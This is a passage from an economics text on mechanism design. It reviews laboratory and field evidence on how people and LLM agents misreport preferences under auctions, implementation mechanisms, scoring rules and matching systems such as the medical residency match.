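More capable models had little room to improve. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within three cents of their values on average under the usual description. The menu description made two of them worse. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly worked out the best bid for an auction in which the winner pays her own bid, rather than for the auction it was in. Some people who read the menu description made the same mistake. The menu description omits the phrase "second-highest bid", which may be what tells readers that this is not an ordinary auction.

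Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language models in matching markets described as job placement, high-school admissions or nursery places. Matches were generally more stable and efficient when the models used a mechanism than when they negotiated freely. The models also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people did in comparable experiments, under both ordinary and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.

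But the models were not always more honest under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not. So strategy-proofness alone does not explain when they are honest. They may report honestly by default, without working out whether it benefits them. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which models ranked schools less honestly when prompted to plan for rejections.

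## Laboratory evidence on elaborate incentive schemes

Strategy-proof mechanisms cannot implement every choice rule a designer might want, so economists have invented more demanding schemes that in theory can. Some require participants to predict each other's reactions several moves ahead. Others use small rewards and penalties that make honesty best only for someone who works out the odds.

### A fact that both traders know and no court can check

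Suppose a buyer orders a custom-made part that turns out to be worth either 70 or 20 to her. Both traders will know which, and they want to agree in advance on a price of 35 if it is worth 70 and 10 if it is worth 20. A court cannot tell the two cases apart, so it cannot enforce such a contract. If the price depended on what the buyer said, she would always say it was worth 20.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that a mechanism with at most three stages can solve problems like this. Their result covers almost any choice rule in settings with money or another private good. It assumes that participants reason backwards from the last stage, and that each expects the others to do so too. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a version with these steps:

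1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. The seller accepts the announcement or challenges it. If he accepts, she pays 35 after "high" and 10 after "low".
3. If he challenges, she pays a fine of 25 and receives a counter-offer, at a price of 75 after "high" and 25 after "low". If she buys, the seller gets the price and her fine. If she refuses, he pays a fine of 25 too, and nobody gets the part.

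The counter-offer tests the buyer's honesty. If she said "low" about a part worth 70, she gains by buying it for 25. If "low" was true, the counter-offer costs more than the part is worth, so she refuses. The table shows what each trader gets when the part is worth 70.

| Buyer announces | Seller | Buyer's reply to the counter-offer | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | accepts | none | 35 | 35 |
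| "high" | challenges | refuses | −25 | −25 |
| "low" | accepts | none | 60 | 10 |
| "low" | challenges | buys | 20 | 50 |
| "low" | challenges | refuses | −25 | −25 |

A seller who expects the buyer to reply sensibly challenges only false announcements. The buyer therefore expects a payoff of 35 from telling the truth and 20 from lying.

### Fear of a false challenge

Subjects played the last two stages almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and less than 5% of true announcements. Buyers accepted the counter-offer more than 90% of the time after a lie and always refused it after the truth. But buyers with a high-value part lied more than 30% of the time.

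Buyers lied because they feared that the seller would challenge them for telling the truth. A buyer who truthfully reports a high value earns 35 if the seller accepts the report but loses 25 if he challenges it. Even if she is certain that he would challenge a lie, she should lie if she thinks the chance that he will challenge the truth is above one in four. At the challenge rates Aghion and colleagues observed, telling the truth earned more, but most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, believed that lying would. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying, not from the fines.

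In another treatment, sellers could not challenge a buyer who announced "high". This removed the buyers' fear, and they lied far less. The option to challenge a "high" announcement serves no purpose when only the buyer makes an announcement, but more complicated problems, in which both sides must announce something, still need it. In a 1996 experiment, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavaş also found that shorter mechanisms can do better. They tested mechanisms that split one decision into small stages. The versions with 8 and 12 stages gave participants the right incentives but did worse than a 4-stage version, which did not.

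The shorter mechanism did not solve a second problem, which is that buyers lie more often when the traders are slightly unsure of the part's quality. When each trader received a private signal of the quality that was correct 90% or 95% of the time, buyers with a high signal announced "low" 15 to 25 percentage points more often, and they did not become more truthful with experience. Signals correct 99% of the time led to as many lies as signals correct 95% of the time. A seller who sees a high signal and hears "low" cannot tell whether the buyer is lying or received a different signal, so he has less reason to risk a challenge. Buyers therefore expected lies to go unchallenged more often.

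Theorists had predicted trouble of this kind. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors proved that any such mechanism has an equilibrium with bad outcomes under some arbitrarily small departure from shared knowledge, unless the choice rule is Maskin monotonic. A rule is Maskin monotonic if, when preferences change, it keeps choosing the same outcome as long as that outcome has not fallen behind any alternative in anyone's ranking. The traders' price rule fails this condition. When the part's value rises from 20 to 70, buying it for 10 becomes an even better deal for the buyer and the seller's preferences stay the same, yet the rule raises the price from 10 to 35.

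### Retaliation

Aghion and colleagues chose amounts that made it expensive for a buyer to take revenge on a seller who challenged her. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, studied a setting where revenge was cheap. The seller could first spend effort to make the good more valuable, and the buyer then announced its value on a finer scale. Buyers usually understated the value slightly. Sellers rarely challenged these small lies, and when they did, buyers usually refused the counter-offer. Across the experiment, buyers refused 80% of counter-offers, leaving both sides with large fines and no trade.

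Suppose the good is worth 200, the buyer says 190, and the seller challenges her with a counter-offer at 195. She has already paid a nonrefundable fine, so refusing the counter-offer costs her only 5. Her refusal costs the seller the 195 price, the buyer's fine he would have received, and a fine of his own. In Aghion and colleagues' experiment, when buyers lied about a part worth 70, refusing cost them 45 and cost the seller 75.

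Random mistakes cannot explain why buyers refused so often, because buyers would then also have accepted counter-offers that they should have refused. Two weeks earlier, the subjects had filled in a questionnaire measuring how readily they return unkindness. Buyers with high scores told significantly more small lies, presumably because they knew they would refuse a counter-offer and expected the seller to guess this.

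Two redesigns kept the theoretical incentives intact, but buyers still lied and refused counter-offers. A stronger reward for honesty reduced small lies, but buyers refused many counter-offers, and some overstated the value because they feared the seller would challenge a true announcement. Much lower fines led many buyers to announce the lowest possible value, pay the fine and buy at the low counter-offer price. Only 34.5% of announcements were true under this design, and buyers refused 65% of counter-offers after small lies. When pairs could opt out, only about 35% kept either redesigned mechanism.

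Fehr, Powell and Wilkening later had better results with a different mechanism, which they report in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021). In the online appendix, they prove that any mechanism of the standard three-stage form can fail for some combination of vengeful buyers and less vengeful sellers, unless the price is the same whatever the good is worth. They therefore designed a mechanism that gives the seller a grievance exactly when he ought to challenge, so that his wish to retaliate helps enforcement. They found high rates of truth-telling and efficiency under it. The designer of such a mechanism has to know how people resent each other as well as what they value.

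Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, changed the order of moves instead. In their two-stage mechanisms, both traders report what they know at the same time, so neither has to decide whether to accuse the other after hearing an announcement. The mechanisms can implement any choice rule when the traders have shared knowledge of the facts, and Chen and colleagues prove that they also withstand small amounts of uncertainty. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which shows only that some small departures from shared knowledge cause trouble. In their experiments, the new design produced more honesty and more efficient results than several earlier mechanisms, and it led traders to invest efficiently beforehand. Subjects were willing to use it when they had a choice, unlike most of the pairs in the 2014 experiment. Elaborate enforcement schemes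 can therefore work, but designers found a workable one only after seeing people misplay earlier versions.

### Making a false report an explicit lie

The buyers who told the truth even though they expected to lose by it suggest that a designer could instead rely on people's preference for honesty. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) proved in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* that if participants know the relevant facts and have even a tiny preference for honesty, a simple mechanism can implement any choice function, provided the available punishments meet a certain condition. Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* how much a designer can gain from people's dislike of lying when the incentives alone are too weak.

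In one experiment, two workers share a delicate task and a routine one. Each is privately a beginner or an expert. The employer wants to pay experts more and give them the delicate task, and to split both tasks between workers of equal skill. Honesty is a dominant strategy for every worker. For beginners, claiming to be an expert is also dominant, because the higher pay exactly makes up for the harder work. The false claim also earns the other worker $2 more, whatever that worker's type. If both always claim to be experts, the workers do better and the employer does worse than if both are honest.

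No change to the rules can remove this second equilibrium while keeping honesty a best choice whatever a worker believes about the other. In any mechanism that produces the employer's outcomes, a beginner can copy an expert's moves, and the two workers then get what two experts would get. Rafael Repullo proved an early version of this impossibility result in 1985.

The designer can still make the false claim slightly risky. Brown and colleagues added a third message, which was to leave the question blank. The table shows a beginner's own payoff in this version.

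| The other worker | She says "beginner" | She says "expert" | She leaves it blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "beginner" | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| says "expert" | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| leaves it blank | $4 | $2 | $2 |

Honesty is now the worker's only dominant strategy. Separately, some subjects had to type "I am an expert" or "I am a beginner", while others typed neutral labels such as "Option A". A third of the 159 subjects played employers, who made no decisions but earned less when the messages did not match the workers' types, as when beginners claimed to be experts.

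| Messages | Labels | Beginners who chose the honest message | Change in employer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | neutral | 20% | baseline of $3.27 |
| Three | neutral | 27% | +$0.29 |
| Two | explicit | 65% | +$0.90 |
| Three | explicit | 51% | +$0.77 |

The explicit labels changed behaviour far more than the third message, whose effect under neutral labels was too small to distinguish from chance. The third message added little incentive in practice, because workers almost never left the question blank. With neutral labels, a beginner who claimed to be an expert lost about five cents on average and raised her partner's earnings by about $2. A worker who hoped for the same favour in return had good reason to ignore the dominant strategy.

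False claims cost employers money under both kinds of label, so concern for employers cannot explain the difference. Workers' combined earnings fell by about as much as employers' rose, so the labels mostly moved money between the two groups. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports a similar effect in an experiment framed as a political reform. People were more truthful when a false report meant lying to another participant, although the setting reduced social distance. A mechanism that gives people reasons to lie may therefore sometimes do better than one designed to remove them, if enough people are honest anyway.

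### Paying people to state a probability

Some schemes involve no other participants at all. Experimenters often want to know how likely a subject thinks an event is, and they pay her in a way that makes the honest answer best. Under the binarized scoring rule, her answer changes her chance of winning a fixed prize. If she reports a probability r, she wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. If she believes the event has probability p, her overall chance of winning is

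> 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. Reporting honestly is best even if she dislikes risk, because she either wins the prize or doesn't, and she wants the best chance of winning. The table shows her chances of winning if she believes the event has a 30% probability.

| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
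|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 40% | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested the rule with events whose probabilities they had told the subjects, so they could identify every false report. When subjects had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of subjects consistently reported the truth. This information made reports less truthful, and the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. In a further test, most subjects who chose directly among the payoffs did not choose the one that the theory assumes is best.

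The table suggests why. Reporting 40% instead of 30% lowers a subject's overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, and it makes her chance more even across the two cases. She has to weigh the cases by their probabilities to see that she is worse off. A subject who knows only that honesty serves her best doesn't have to do this calculation. An experimenter may therefore get better answers by withholding the formula, as long as subjects trust the assurance that honesty is best.

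### Paying people to state a price

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure works similarly for prices. To find the lowest price an owner would accept for an object, the experimenter asks her to name a price, then draws another at random. She sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as hers and otherwise keeps the object. Naming her true value is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in a second-price auction, where laboratory bidders also make mistakes.

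Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave subjects a card that they could exchange for $2, so its true value was not in doubt. Naming $3 instead of $2 changes the result only if the drawn price is between the two, and the subject then misses a chance to sell for more than $2. Yet five out of six subjects named the wrong price at first. Cason and Plott found that many answers made sense for someone who thought she would receive the price she named, and so had a reason to ask for more than $2.

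With an ordinary object such as a mug, the experimenter would have taken those answers for the subjects' real valuations. The problem also affects evidence about other mechanisms. Aghion and colleagues used a similar procedure to measure buyers' beliefs about challenges, so some of the pessimism they found may be measurement error. Their treatment without challenges to "high" supports the same explanation and does not depend on that procedure.

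A version with a falling price would be obviously strategy-proof, like the offers to television stations in the spectrum sale. The experimenter would start with a high offer and lower it towards a hidden, randomly drawn price. The owner could quit at any time and keep the card.

### Pay schemes that workers do not see through

In these experiments, misunderstanding usually hurt the person who designed the scheme. But an employer can also gain from it, as in the theory of mechanisms that participants cannot solve. Suppose a worker earns $1 for every parcel she packs above a weekly target, and the target is whatever she packed the week before. If she goes from 100 parcels to 110 and stays there, she earns $10 in the first week and nothing after that, because her target has risen to 110. A worker who sees this has little reason to speed up, so the employer can gain when workers miss it.

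Johannes Abeler, David Huffman and Collin Raymond studied elaborate incentive schemes in field and laboratory experiments. One scheme gave workers a perverse incentive to work less, but its complexity hid this incentive, so they worked harder than people who fully understood the scheme would have. A pay scheme that looks badly designed on paper therefore served the employer well.

The firm can gain more from the extra effort than the workers lose by exerting it, but the workers do not necessarily share in that gain. In the parcel example, the worker who fails to notice the rising target misses out on most of the bonus she expected. Her employer would lose this advantage if she noticed how the target moved or a colleague explained it to her.

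## Evidence from matching systems and auctions in use

Laboratory experimenters can identify false reports because they assign the subjects' values. Researchers who study working systems do not know participants' true preferences, such as which hospitals a medical graduate prefers, so they detect mistakes in other ways. Some ask participants afterwards whether they reported honestly. Some recruit people who have just used a system and pay them to do a similar task with known values. Others search official records for choices that make no sense under any preferences, such as asking to pay for a place that the university also offers free.

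### The American medical match

The clearinghouse that places American medical graduates now uses applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Couples who apply together slightly weaken its incentive guarantee, but Li cites simulations that put an applicant's chance of gaining from a false list at about 1 in 10,000. The clearinghouse prominently advises applicants to rank programmes in order of preference.

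Alex Rees-Jones surveyed 579 graduating students, and 17% said that their lists did not show their true order of preference. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, note that only 5% gave strategic reasons. The other 12% cited reasons such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. Someone who ranks a hospital highly because it is near her family has arguably reported her true preference, so the 17% may overstate misreporting. It may also be too low, since people may not want to admit to a false list. The answers also depend heavily on the question. When Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, surveyed 140 students at one medical school, 63% said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their lists at least moderately, though it should not influence an honest list at all.

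In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) avoided these problems by paying participants according to where they placed in a simulated match. They recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools shortly after the deadline for the 2017 match. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five imaginary programmes, which paid gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. A student who matched nowhere got $5. The instructions said that the exercise used the clearinghouse's standard algorithm. An honest list ranked the programmes from $50 down to $7.50.

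Even so, 23.3% of the students submitted a different list. About two-thirds of them listed all five programmes in the wrong order, and most of the rest left some out. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of that gap comes from the test scores that the experimenters assigned at random, which affected both the students' chances of admission and their behaviour. Misranking was about twice as common among students with scores in the second-lowest tenth (28.6%) as among those in the second-highest (14.0%).

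Students who did well on a reasoning test made fewer mistakes. Women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misrank. Students who had taken advice from the clearinghouse's website were 12 points more likely to rank honestly, though they may already have been more careful.

Behavior in the experiment seems to reflect behavior in the real match. Among students who admitted that they had misreported their preferences to the clearinghouse, 33.0% also misranked in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. To test whether students were protecting themselves from disappointment, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of them where they expected to match and reminded them of the answer as they wrote their lists. The reminder made no difference, although it is a weak test of that explanation.

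### Applicants who turn down a scholarship

Graduate programmes in psychology in Israel switched to a form of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. An applicant might sensibly rank programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second, and A without a scholarship third. She has no good reason to rank A without a scholarship above A with one, because the scholarships carry prestige and no obligations, nobody else sees the lists, and the amounts run from about $2,000 a year to more than $55,000 over five years.

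Applicants could rank some programmes both with and without a scholarship. Hassidim and colleagues found 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included the unfunded version of such a programme. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the funded version lower or left it out. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter that a false list could only hurt them, and a warning popped up if someone ranked only one version. A principled dislike of scholarships cannot explain all of these lists, because 24 of the 289 lists that included several such programmes put the scholarship first at one programme but not at another.

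The applicants who did this tended to be weaker, and those whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely to do it as the rest. Ability and expected competition go together in real admissions. To separate the two, Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed Li's laboratory game of ranked prizes, where priority scores were assigned by chance. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest.

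Only 29 of the 53 people who had turned down a scholarship in this way and later answered a telephone survey admitted it. Surveys of other matches may therefore miss many false lists.

Hungary assigns university places through a much larger national system, and students can again list a programme with or without a tuition waiver. Adding the waiver version of a programme already on the list is free. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants passed up a waiver they could have asked for. An earlier version, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), shows that applicants with weaker academic records did so more often, as did applicants from better-off families, to whom a waiver presumably matters less.

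A 2012 reform helped to separate the causes of these mistakes. The government sharply cut the number of waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences, and changed little in other fields. In the affected fields, the rate of mistakes more than quadrupled. Applicants had not suddenly become worse at reasoning, so many must have left out the waiver because they thought they would not get it.

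### How much the mistakes cost

An applicant loses nothing by leaving out a scholarship she had no chance of winning. In *Strategic ‘Mistakes’* (2017), Artemov, Che and He used data from Victoria, Australia, to show how common such harmless omissions are. Applicants there could list a university course at full fees or at a government-subsidised price. Of the 2,915 who listed a full-fee course also offered at the lower price, 1,009 left out the cheaper version. Adding it would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of them, depending on how high they would have ranked it.

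| System | Applicants who left out the cheaper version or ranked it lower | Share of them whose own result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, psychology, 2014–15 | 19% | 2–8% |
| Hungary, universities | 11% | 12–19% |
| Victoria, Australia, 2007 | 35% | 1–20% |

In the middle column, the Israeli and Australian figures are percentages of people who had listed the more expensive version, while the Hungarian figure is a percentage of college applicants in general. The Israeli row counts each applicant once.

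Applicants in Victoria, Australia, could revise their lists over several months. As time passed, more of them left out cheaper courses, but fewer did so in a way that affected their result. Those who learned that their exam score was better than expected also made fewer consequential mistakes. Applicants seem to correct their lists when a mistake would affect their result.

Artemov, Che and He (2023), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that applicants know their own scores, that colleges rank applicants by score, and that applicants make only mistakes that barely hurt them. In a large enough market, almost every applicant may submit a false list, yet nearly everyone gets her favorite among the colleges that would admit her, and the outcome is close to the one honest lists would produce.

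This reassures a designer only where applicants can tell which places are out of reach. Some school systems, including New York's, break ties by a lottery held after families submit their lists. Every school is therefore still possible when a student applies, and leaving one out can lose the student a place there. Hungarian applicants also misjudged their chances fairly often. The figures above imply that one to two in every hundred of them lost a waiver, worth $6,600 on average.

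Most of what those applicants lost went to others. A student who passes up a waiver frees it for someone else, who on average comes from a poorer family. Many poorer applicants list only places with waivers, so these mistakes also raise the number of people who go to university.

False lists also make it harder to predict the effects of a reform. Suppose a student leaves out a selective school because it would never take her, and the district then gives students like her priority there. An analyst who reads her old list as her true preferences will conclude that she doesn't want the school. In simulations by Artemov and colleagues, predictions that assumed applicants would submit the same lists after a reform got 40% of assignments wrong. Inferring preferences only from the colleges that each applicant could have entered cut the error to 4.5%.

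### When the organiser's assurance is wrong

Google wrongly claimed that honest bidding was best in its early advertising auction, just as the medical match had once wrongly assured graduates that honesty was best. The auction sold several slots at once and charged the winner of each the next-highest bid. Li recounts that Google advertised this as a use of "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory", presumably Vickrey's.

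With more than one slot, however, charging each winner the next-highest bid no longer makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. In the earlier search advertising example, the honest bids are $10 from Ann, $8 from Bob and $4 from Carol, and each bid is halved for the second slot. Ann then wins the top slot for $8 and gains $2. If she bids $7 instead, Bob takes the top slot and she pays $2 for the second, which is worth $5 to her, so she gains $3.

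Distrust explains little of the misreporting in today's matches. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, 97.3% of students trusted the clearinghouse to run its algorithm honestly, and almost a quarter misranked anyway. Only three Israeli applicants in the telephone survey attributed their choices to misunderstanding or mistrusting the system. Misplaced trust was the danger in the old assurance to medical graduates. Those who believed it could not easily find out that it was wrong, because applicants see where they were placed but not where a different list would have placed them.

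### The 2017 broadcast spectrum auction

The US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcast rights from television stations in an auction that did not depend on that kind of trust. The auction was part of the $19.8 billion spectrum sale described earlier. The commission wanted to free frequencies for wireless internet, so the stations that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels.

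Suppose, for example, that three stations all interfere with one another and only two channels are left, so the commission has to buy out one station. Staying on the air is worth $12 million to station A, $9 million to B and $5 million to C. The offers start at $20 million and fall together. A quits the auction when they drop below $12 million, and B quits when they drop below $9 million. C no longer fits on either channel, so the commission buys it at the last offer of $9 million. A station that quits cannot return, which makes this one of the reverse greedy procedures described earlier.

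The commission's task in the real auction was far harder. Before lowering an offer, it had to know whether that station could still fit alongside all the others staying on the air. This is a version of colouring a map so that no two neighbours share a colour. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly, so the commission combined several advanced algorithms.

An error in the commission's software would not have changed a station's best strategy. If an error had made the program classify C as no longer fitting when the offer was $15 million, the commission would have paid too much, but C's best strategy would still have been to quit only if the offer fell below $5 million.

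The guarantee applies to an owner with one station. If a company owned both B and C, it could have B quit as soon as A did. The commission would then have to buy C for about $12 million instead of $9 million, and B would stay on the air either way. The auction's revenues do not show how well station owners bid, because only the owners know what their licences are worth to them. But the auction does show that a regulator can use an obviously strategy-proof design at this scale even when its own calculations are very hard.

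### What strategy-proof rules cost in practice

A single station owner could have a simple choice because she was selling one thing for money. Strategy-proof rules have larger drawbacks when people want several things and no money changes hands, as with university courses. Harvard Business School used a draft, in which students took turns receiving courses from lists they had submitted, and the order reversed each round. A draft is not strategy-proof, since a student whose favourite course never fills up does better to claim a popular one first. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon found in 2012 that students did misreport and that this reduced their welfare. Students still fared better under the draft than under the strategy-proof alternative, random priority, in which each student chooses all her courses in one turn.

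Suppose Ann and Bob each take two of four courses, and each course has one place.

| Course | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 5 |
| X | 5 | 10 |
| Y | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Under random priority, whoever goes first takes both W and X for a total of 15, and the other gets 5. In a draft with honest lists, if Ann picks first, she gets W, Bob gets X and then Y, and Ann gets Z, so Ann's total is 11 and Bob's is 14. Before the lottery, each can expect 12.5 from the draft and only 10 from random priority. Random priority does worse because the first student uses her second pick on the other student's favourite course, which she wants only slightly more than the next one.

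A similar drawback arises when each person gets only one place. In *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, Ortega and Klein (2022) used the lists that 10,131 students in Budapest submitted for secondary schools in 2015 to calculate the assignments other rules would have produced. These rules included the rank-minimizing mechanism that the Colchester parents tried.

| Result in Budapest | Rank-minimizing | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
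|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of assigned school | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Position for the worst-placed student | about 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Students with a stronger claim to a school they preferred | 46% | 45% | none |
| Students without a place | 2,559 | 2,508 | 2,704 |

Only part of the gap between 1.48 and 2.1 is due to strategy-proofness, because deferred acceptance also respects every school's priorities. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof but lets students trade their priorities, so its gap of about 0.4 places is a better measure of the loss from strategy-proofness. The size of that loss also depends on which losses are counted. Ortega and Klein cite a finding from New York that about 2% of students could have moved to a school they preferred without making anyone else worse off. The rank-minimizing mechanism gains more because it gives some students schools lower on their lists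 so that others can move further up theirs.

These calculations assume that students would submit the same lists under a rule that gives them a reason to lie. Ortega and Klein tested this by letting between 20% and 80% of the students who could gain from a lie tell one, and the average barely changed. But people also tell lies that do not benefit them. In the Colchester experiment, the rank-minimizing mechanism's advantage over deferred acceptance was less than half what it would have been with honest lists. The Budapest lists may not be honest to begin with, since Shorrer and Sóvágó found many neglected waivers in Hungary. When Ortega and Klein used estimated preferences instead, the gap between the mechanisms grew.

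*Improving Residency Matching Through Computational Optimization* reports similar gains for medical training. Over nine years of data, an optimizing program placed applicants at an average position of 2.40 on their preference lists, compared with 2.85 under deferred acceptance. Such a program gives applicants reasons to misreport their preferences too, so the gain depends on whether they keep submitting the same lists.

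### A market that gave up strategy-proofness

Israel made this trade-off in 2014, when it added a round of trading to the random priority system it had used for about 25 years to assign medical graduates to hospitals for internships. A computer first simulates the lottery many times to estimate each intern's chance of each hospital, then trades chances between interns. If Ann and Bob each have a 10% chance of hospital X and a 10% chance of hospital Y, and Ann prefers X while Bob prefers Y, a trade can give Ann a 20% chance of X and Bob a 20% chance of Y. Bronfman and colleagues (2015) reported in *Assigning Israeli medical graduates to internships* that the trades moved the average student up by 0.91 places in their ranking of hospitals.

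An intern can sometimes gain by claiming to want a popular hospital, because a chance of a place there is valuable in the trading. Very few interns can gain much this way, and the organisers told them so repeatedly. In *Too smart for their own good*, Rosenfeld and Hassidim (2020) asked 239 of the 640 interns in the 2018 class for their true rankings after the assignment and compared these with the lists they had submitted. None of the 239 had ranked honestly. An honest list would have been better for 62% of them, even with everyone else misreporting. The new system improved the average intern's expected result by less than 1% compared with a random priority lottery in which everyone ranked honestly, a difference that could be due to chance.

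The measurement is imperfect because interns had to rank 25 hospitals again from scratch, so some differences between the two lists may be mistakes or changes of mind. Only 10% said they had changed their first choice, which is hard to reconcile with an average correlation of only 0.11 between the true and submitted lists. But official records support the main finding. The average position of Ichilov, a sought-after hospital in Tel Aviv, worsened from 3.5 in 2013 to 5.1 in 2018, while less popular hospitals moved up. The true preferences that the 2018 class reported, however, looked much like the lists interns had submitted under the old lottery.

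Before the 2019 assignment, Hassidim presented these results at the conference that most interns attend and urged them to rank honestly. Of the 116 who answered the next survey, 112 had still misreported. The new system now did about 1% worse than an honest lottery would have, again a difference that could be due to chance. Three-quarters of the interns said they understood at least the main properties of the mechanism. The old lottery was preferred by 41%, and the new system by 30%.
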